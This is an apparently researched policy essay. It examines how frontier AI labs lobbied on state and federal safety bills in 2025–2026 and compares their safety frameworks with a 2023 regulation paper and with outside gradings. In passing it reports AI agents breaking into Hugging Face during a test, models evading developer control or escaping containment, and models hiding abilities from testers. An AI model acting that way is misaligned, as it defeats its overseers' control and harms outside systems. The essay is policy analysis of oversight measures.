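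He also endorsed four California bills. One, SB 813, creates a process for the state to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and another, AB 1405, sets standards for AI auditors. The other two cover companion chatbots used by children and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and said it was doing so now because of the recent jump in capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Newsom signed two of the four.

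All four had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them. A veto was still possible, as SB 1047 had shown, so the endorsement could still help. But the text was already settled, so OpenAI gave up no influence over it by endorsing. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", although Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it in 2025. OpenAI praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it, but support that comes mainly after laws pass does not show that the company wanted them.

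He wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it was not exactly what the company would have designed. He did not name a federal bill that OpenAI would back.

OpenAI calls its state strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on a common standard which Congress later adopts. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) compares this strategy with the millions that Brockman's political group was spending to override state rules. Stan considers the two consistent because OpenAI's concern is who writes the law. That could explain why OpenAI fought SB 53 in draft and embraced it afterwards. It explains the California endorsements less well, since other people had written those bills.

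The 2026 record is mixed, but it fits corrosive capture less neatly than the 2025 record does. OpenAI asked for binding duties, including some it described as costly, and had stopped proposing voluntary cooperation as a substitute for state law. Its plan still included no power to block a model. The change also followed a break-in that exposed OpenAI to public anger and investigation, so the company could have made most of the same statements to repair its reputation. Philip Morris had similar reasons for supporting FDA regulation in 2001.

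### The call to slow down and the White House accord

Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that AI agents acting together might be able to seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps within six months. The news agency ANI summarised his remedy as outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

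A slower pace would cost a lab revenue, and Anthropic later delayed a training run, which gives some support to the view that the labs were sincere. Critics reply that a cartel would also want coordination among leading firms, but this objection applies mainly to the second step, because an evaluator inside one lab's offices doesn't restrict that lab's rivals.

On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Brockman signed for OpenAI. According to Reuters, the companies committed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

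The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it belongs near the bottom of the July paper's scale of compliance options. OpenAI had asked for a mandatory law 20 days earlier, but signing the accord did not contradict that request, since a company can want both. The accord would become evidence of corrosive capture if the signatories later cited it as a reason for Congress not to act.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

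On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a small number of congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

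Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes how hard it would be to get the order. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The labs would choose and pay the evaluators, who could certify themselves.

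Anthropic's draft required the government to prove in court that a model was dangerous, against a company that knew far more about it, whereas the licensing proposals of 2023 had required the developer to show that its model was safe enough. Clark, who had co-written a paper that envisaged outside approval for risky training runs, was still at Anthropic when it circulated the draft.

Most of the preemption in Anthropic's draft followed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

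Bores found the draft weaker than Anthropic's own framework from June. He argued that, under the condition the company had set then, its bill should not have overridden any state law. The company had also given at least $40 million to a group that opposes such laws.

Other readers were kinder to the bill. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects the reactions, including one from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe works. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. He liked its provisions on auditors' access to information, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdown and the authority to write detailed rules later. He also thought it strange that the bill didn't require auditors to have a government licence, because they would compete to offer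 labs the least bothersome audit.

Bullock suggested a motive that neither theory of capture covers. Someone who takes safety seriously might still limit those two powers if they expected a president to abuse them, and Anthropic had reason to expect it. The Pentagon had banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic might therefore want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it.

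This would explain the court order, and perhaps the lack of authority to write new rules. It does not explain why auditors should not need a license or why state courts should lose their powers, since Trump does not control California's judges. The draft fits corrosive capture on those clauses, whatever its drafters intended. Anthropic would have escaped the stricter state rules it might otherwise face, in exchange for a federal law that was hard to use against it.

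Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days with a more ordinary explanation for the preemption. He said some members of Congress will not pass any safety law unless it limits state or federal regulation, so a bill that ignores them will fail. He also pointed out that a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release, and that labs would have to report when a model broke containment and reached outside systems. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement at length.

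The Hugging Face attack would therefore have required a report. It would not have come close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the power to block a model would not have applied. Cimino said the company had copied this threshold from California law and agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. He said Amodei's ideas about pace were missing because Anthropic was still working out whether they could be written as legislation.

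He promised clearer wording on preemption, with a role for states in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the commitment on 20 October. Amodei's proposal followed on 30 November and included a power to block unsafe models and a liability provision.

The leak therefore changes how one should read Anthropic's earlier record. Its public positions through June 2026 fit sincere concern better than either kind of capture, but the draft it showed legislators in private was weaker than those positions. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described the same gap between AI companies' public and private positions two years earlier. Anthropic improved its terms after outsiders read them, and outsiders might not have been able to read them without the leak.

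### A federal floor

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

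The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would also turn the Act's preemption clause into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The July bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Trahan's proposal tests the labs' stated positions more than anything in 2025 did. A federal floor meets Anthropic's June condition, because no state would lose a stronger law. It also gives OpenAI the binding national standard for a handful of large developers that Lehane asked for, but not the single rulebook the company has wanted since its 2025 submission. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Once she does, a lab that objects only to the floor will have shown that it cared more about relief from state laws than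 about a mandatory federal law.

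## The 2023 recommendations compared with the labs' safety frameworks

The labs wrote their own safety rules while legislators were still debating what to require of them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, two months after the July paper. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these documents at the time, so they are good evidence of how much of the paper's advice the labs would accept voluntarily. The later revisions are better evidence, because a promise is easy to keep until a model comes close to triggering it.

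### What the July paper asked developers to do

Anderljung and colleagues proposed an initial set of safety standards, the first of which was a risk assessment with two kinds of test. Developers would evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training. They would also test controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. These tests might check whether the model refuses harmful requests or whether it can hide its abilities from testers.

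The second standard was outside scrutiny, particularly before release. It called for auditors and testers to have enough skill, money and time, and enough access to the model to test it under realistic conditions. The results would go to the public or to a regulator.

Under the third standard, the assessed risk would determine how a developer could release the model. The paper illustrated this with four levels, each with an example from biology.

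| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer some school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise the scientific literature but has no new insights | Release it, keep the weights from risky parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
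| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with tested safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

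After release, developers would run a lighter assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and before any large update. If a model proved more dangerous than they had thought, they would tighten its safeguards or withdraw it.

The authors also expected frontier models to need further standards. One was to avoid large jumps in capability, perhaps by limiting how much more computation a new model could use than the largest model known to be safe. If the limit were four times (an invented figure) and that model had used 10^25 FLOP, the new one could use at most 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Before training a full model, developers would experiment on small versions to predict what it could do. They would also set up internal audits and protect their models with state-of-the-art security. A separate part of the paper discussed reporting to government.

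Few specialists would have found this list extreme. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% at least somewhat agreed that labs should commission outside audits, and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Three frameworks and their revisions

Anthropic's framework originally used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. More capable models would need a higher level of protection. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had adequate safeguards. That commitment was close to the bottom row of the July paper's table but stricter in one way, because it covered training as well as release.

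The first version also set precise rules for testing. Anthropic would test its models every three months, or sooner if their effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as added computing power. Testers would spend 1% of a model's computation on drawing out its abilities, and would leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic removed much of this detail in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it extended the three-month testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold margin with general requirements because, it said, specific methods go out of date and nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests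 for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and had revised the new version four times by July. Anthropic (2026) lists most of these versions and explains the changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. It planned to test models each time their effective compute doubled.

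The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels. A model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI had judged safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, but it now called that method flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. The new version clarified how the company would use tests, but made it harder to say exactly what would count as passing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the AI safety newsletter ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

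Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the first version, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The second version, in February 2025, dropped these intervals and added recommended levels of security. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks and covered models that might resist human control in more detail.

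A resemblance between the July paper and the frameworks doesn't prove that the paper influenced the frameworks. Several labs had already tested models with outside experts, and Shevlane and colleagues had proposed dangerous-capability evaluations in May 2023. Some people who worked on the papers also worked for the labs, and they may have put the same ideas in both the papers and the frameworks.

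### How the texts compare

The table below compares the paper's recommendations with Anthropic's framework of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. "Weakened" means a framework includes the measure with more exceptions or less detail than the paper recommended. "Later dropped" means an earlier version of the framework included some form of the measure and the version compared here does not.

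| Recommendation of July 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| Test at set points during training | Later dropped | Weakened | Later dropped |
| Test controllability | Adopted | Weakened | Weakened |
| Give outside experts access, time and resources | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Tie release rules to assessed risk | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
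| Withhold a model whose severe risks remain | Later dropped | Weakened | Weakened |
| Reassess released models every few months | Adopted | Weakened | Weakened |
| Avoid large jumps in capability | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Predict capabilities before training | Later dropped | Weakened | Weakened |
| Audit internally | Adopted | Weakened | Weakened |
| Maintain strong security | Weakened | Adopted | Weakened |
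| Report to government | Later dropped | Absent | Weakened |

Some of these marks are open to dispute, and counting them would give an internal audit the same weight as withholding a dangerous model. Still, it is fairly clear that all three labs adopted the measures for finding out what their models can do and committed to a process for responding. They were much less willing to accept limits on how fast they could proceed or to guarantee outsiders a role.

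The July paper recommended giving outside testers adequate access and time. OpenAI's commitment is weaker. It promises independent evaluation of a model's capabilities if the company decides that the model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Anthropic has more detailed rules for outside reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company, must see nearly everything and may publish criticism. A full review is compulsory only when the model can automate AI research to an extreme degree and Anthropic has cut so much from its public report that an outside researcher couldn't properly judge the risk. Otherwise, a review takes place only if the company chooses to have one or its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. The Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company, gained the power to demand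 reviews only in April 2026.

None of the frameworks limits jumps in capability directly. The old intervals for testing did part of that work, since a lab that had to stop and test after each fourfold increase would notice a jump before it became much larger. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for tests during development if the company's own forecasts suggest a severe risk, which is less use against a jump that nobody forecast. (Google DeepMind sets its alarms below the dangerous level, partly to leave room for progress between tests. The table counts this as a weak form of prediction.)

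Labs' voluntary promises to report to government matter less than they did in 2023, because California and New York now require some reports by law. Anthropic once promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than its ASL-2 protections. Its current policy has no such promise, but the company promises to publish a "Risk Report" on its models every three to six months. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company has not contained.

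### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and divided it into the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If four labs are close to building a dangerous model and only one pauses to develop safeguards, the public faces nearly the same danger, and the lab that paused loses the money and influence it might have used to make AI safer. The company concluded that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

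This is a serious argument, and the July paper gave it as one reason to doubt that self-regulation would be enough. But it applied just as well in September 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive, and wrote that if the policy had always depended on what other labs did, it "could have said that directly". The old policy was not wholly unconditional, though, because from October 2024 it included a footnote stating that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

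Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
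| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover the case that originally worried Anthropic, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless, and the company has no duty to delay in that case. It wrote in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it later used that freedom to delay a training run by six weeks. Because pausing is optional, the public cannot hold the company to it.

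The first situation may also be rare. Open models trail the leading models by only months, and other leading labs may be closer than that, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up.

The policy also defines "highly capable" narrowly. A model qualifies only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible main cause. The promises in the table would not apply to a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but could not do this research.

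Anthropic changed this threshold as its models were approaching an earlier one. Under the 2025 policy, extra duties began when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, although it has a separate one for models in a position to sabotage important work.

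The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid reaching it. The company had said that its assessments of the old threshold were more subjective than it would like, which is a good reason to replace it. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a lab changed a measure because it found a better one or because the old one was inconvenient. A regulator would at least have had no commercial interest in where the threshold was set.

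The rewrite replaced a commitment about what Anthropic would do with more commitments about what it would disclose. Its Risk Reports must cover every publicly available model and some that only its staff use. When the absolute risk is high, Anthropic must say so in the reports, even if rivals pose similar risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Earlier versions required reports on capabilities and safeguards, but those requirements were narrower.

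### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

OpenAI made a similar exception in its April 2025 framework, six months after Anthropic's footnote. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

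The clause makes the most sense when the weights of another developer's model have been published. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, OpenAI prevents very little harm by making its own model refuse, and the refusals would still inconvenience biologists with legitimate questions.

This reasoning begins in the July paper, where Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a model's capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. Under their proposal, though, government-backed rules would also apply to the careless rival. Without such rules, each lab can use the others' behavior to justify its own.

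Suppose one lab has five layers of protection and a competitor has one. OpenAI's last condition would let the first lab cut its protections to two layers, because two is still more protective than one. A third lab with a similar clause could then do the same. Both would still be slightly safer than the worst developer, but that is a weak standard if the worst developer is very unsafe. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy once a dangerous model is in circulation.

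Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent list of conditions for reducing safeguards. It does allow the company to argue in a Risk Report that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument is a major reason for proceeding, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, and the company must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind makes a broader reservation. It describes its protective measures as recommendations for the industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do.

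These clauses are hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out, since they would loosen the rules for the lab that wrote them and impose nothing on others. They fit the corrosive account better, but only if the labs also use their frameworks to argue against binding law. A lab that sincerely wanted a common rule could have written the same clauses while waiting for that rule.

### Who decides that a model has reached a threshold

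In every framework, the company decides whether to release its model. At OpenAI, staff send test results to a Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for more research or recommend safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leaders may act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse the leaders' decision.

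At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Trust. Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal governance councils.

Test scores alone don't determine whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI calls its determination a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how much it trusts the tests. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was still far enough below a threshold. That approach can be stricter, because an inconclusive result counts against the model, but it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever evaluates the argument. By 2026 the company was saying that it could not specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

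Under Basel II, banks' estimates of their own risk became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. A lab's estimates might become less accurate too, even if it acts in good faith, for instance because it gives up on a difficult test before drawing out everything a model can do. But a lab can also decide against its obvious commercial interests, as OpenAI did with an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) then designated Astra the first model to reach that level.

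The framework was also unfinished at the Critical level. For all three areas it tracked, the 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. It didn't describe those safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The strictest rule therefore left OpenAI to set its own safeguard requirements while a valuable model was on hold.

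OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. It planned to monitor models throughout development and build in safeguards earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

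Those changes would bring OpenAI closer to the July paper, which argued that a model can do damage before its release. So would a proposal the company made on 28 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI aspired to develop these into full safety cases, which Anderljung and Korinek had wanted a regulator to examine, but said it was still working on a framework for the practice.

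Revisions have strengthened some parts of the frameworks and weakened others. OpenAI's plans for the stages before release became stricter in 2026, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the same year, Anthropic weakened its promises to hold back but improved its reporting.

### A model that might help a novice make a biological weapon

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a lab has trained a general-purpose model that is very good at biology. In a trial, people with some science education plan the steps for producing a known pathogen much better with the model than with the internet alone. Experts disagree about whether any of them could have actually produced the pathogen.

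Under the July paper's scheme, the dispute affects how a developer should release a model. If the developer can't tell whether there is a severe risk, it may release the model, but it should restrict who can obtain the weights and watch for new ways of drawing out dangerous abilities. If the tests reveal a severe risk, the model moves down a row in the first table, and the developer needs strong safeguards and has to test them too. If a determined user can still get round them, the developer should not release the model.

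OpenAI would check whether the model has reached the High level for biology, which it defines as giving a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. Its tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release of the agent, and include practical tasks such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. After the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group could ask for a "deep dive", such as an experiment in a real laboratory. If the group then finds that the model is High, OpenAI has to secure it against theft and protect it against misuse before releasing it. Possible protections include training the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask, and giving the full version only to trusted customers.

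OpenAI's definition compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with today's tools, each new chatbot would raise the baseline, and a model could appear harmless because earlier models had already made weapons easier to build. The fixed date prevents that when OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous. Under the clause on rivals, competitors' models can still affect OpenAI's next decision, about how much protection is enough.

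Anthropic uses a similar threshold, which a model crosses if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The company already applies its ASL-3 protections to this danger and promises to keep them at least as strong. They include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. Anthropic could therefore apply these existing measures to the new model while the experts continued to argue.

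Suppose testers then find a reliable way past the classifiers and Anthropic can't fix it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had committed not to release a model without adequate protection, unless the footnote about rivals applied. In the current policy, it promises to maintain the safeguards, expects them to meet the stricter industry standard, and warns that it "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting. If Anthropic wanted to go ahead, it would have to analyse the danger in its next Risk Report and explain why the benefits justified it. If the model was significantly more capable than those it had already reported on, it would also have to publish an analysis at release. Because the model does not automate AI research, neither the promises to delay nor the compulsory outside review would apply.

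Google DeepMind would run "early-warning evaluations", which should raise an alarm before a model reaches the critical level. A model would reach the biology threshold if its help to people with low or medium resources added to the expected harm on a severe scale. After an alarm, staff would draw up a response plan and improve the safeguards. They would then write a safety case for release, and an internal council would decide whether it was good enough.

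Ordinarily, the three frameworks and the July paper lead to much the same result, a release with safeguards. They differ when the safeguards fail. The July paper says the model should then stay unreleased. OpenAI's framework says the same unless a rival has already released something comparable. Google DeepMind's own council would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and Anthropic would have to justify the release in writing.

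### Frameworks as pilots for law

The July paper expressed the hope that developers would try out safety practices that could later become legal requirements. This happened to some extent. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which the leading labs had already been doing voluntarily. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a post from May, explains how the company's practices meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

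Both labs also argue for rules beyond their own frameworks. Anthropic writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers, deciding which ones had to submit safety arguments and whether the arguments were adequate. It adds in a footnote that these third parties should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen public bodies that test models before release.

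Trying a practice before it becomes law can produce useful evidence. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months led to hurried work, which the labs could not have discovered by writing a white paper. If a legislature had put that interval into law in 2023, it might have needed years to correct it. This supports the July paper's warning about premature rules.

Someone other than the participant normally judges the results of a pilot program, but Anthropic decided for itself that its testing interval was too short and that its pledge to pause was unwise. Both conclusions made its obligations easier to meet. They may also have been correct, but a legislator who wants to learn from the pilot has mostly Anthropic's account to rely on.

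SB 53 does little to change this, because it leaves most of a framework's content to the company. A lab can reduce what the state can enforce by deleting a promise from the framework it uses to comply, unless the law separately requires that promise. The lab also has a reason not to make ambitious promises there in the first place.

The labs have partly separated their voluntary safety frameworks from their legal compliance documents. Anthropic says it will use separate compliance documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. In its post, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and says the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts. If the compliance document contains only what the law requires, a lab can keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary framework, which it can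 change more freely. This protects labs from being punished for trying something ambitious, but it also makes voluntary practices less likely to become law.

The law seems to have kept a standard on persuasion that OpenAI had dropped. The July paper listed highly persuasive, personalised disinformation among its dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the second version because it judged that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, which begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address them through its usage policies instead. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing and pointed out that the old Critical level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went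 against their own interests.

The EU's code of practice, however, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that developers of the most advanced models have to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the same four risks named in the code. OpenAI had dropped harmful manipulation when it was free to choose, but included it again in this framework, which was written to match the law.

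Yew and Judge feared that voluntary commitments would make legislators think a law unnecessary. The texts alone can't show whether that has happened. A lab uses its framework as a substitute for law when it offers the framework in exchange for exemption. OpenAI came close to doing this in 2025, when it asked California to accept voluntary agreements as compliance. In September 2026, however, it asked Congress for binding rules.

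OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November with a proposal that resembles the July paper's missing recommendation on large jumps. Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic had used the same reasoning to withdraw a promise.

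The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI wanted developers to apply the standards consistently, but left open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would have.

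## Whether the labs followed their frameworks

A lab that urges safety rules on its competitors while neglecting its own gives legislators good reason to doubt its sincerity. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a lab follows its framework, because most of what the framework governs happens inside the company. But they can grade what the labs publish and look at the occasions when keeping a promise would have delayed a lab or cost it money, many of which came in 2026.

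### Three gradings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

The standard was so severe that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 54%. But that is three times the median, so most companies could have done much better by adopting practices that others already used. The gap was widest in risk governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Any company can put an executive in charge of risk, even if nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

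The graders worked for SaferAI, a French non-profit, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the grading, so SaferAI was judging companies by its own idea of good practice. It did publish its reasons for all 780 scores. The bigger limitation is that it graded only documents, so a lab that promised a yearly audit and never held one would score as well as a lab that held it.

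The 2023 White House commitments provide a rough test of whether the labs keep their promises. That July, seven companies, including all three labs, promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, have outsiders red-team their models, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on safety. Nine more companies joined later. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the companies on them. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

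The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found too little evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, so the low average probably reflects secrecy as well as neglect. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, since a lab might have red-teamed its models without them.

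The broadest grading is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Future of Life Institute gave the three labs these grades, on the American school scale from A to F:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C |
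| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

"Existential safety" roughly means preparation for AI that could escape human control. None of the other six companies scored above D+ overall.

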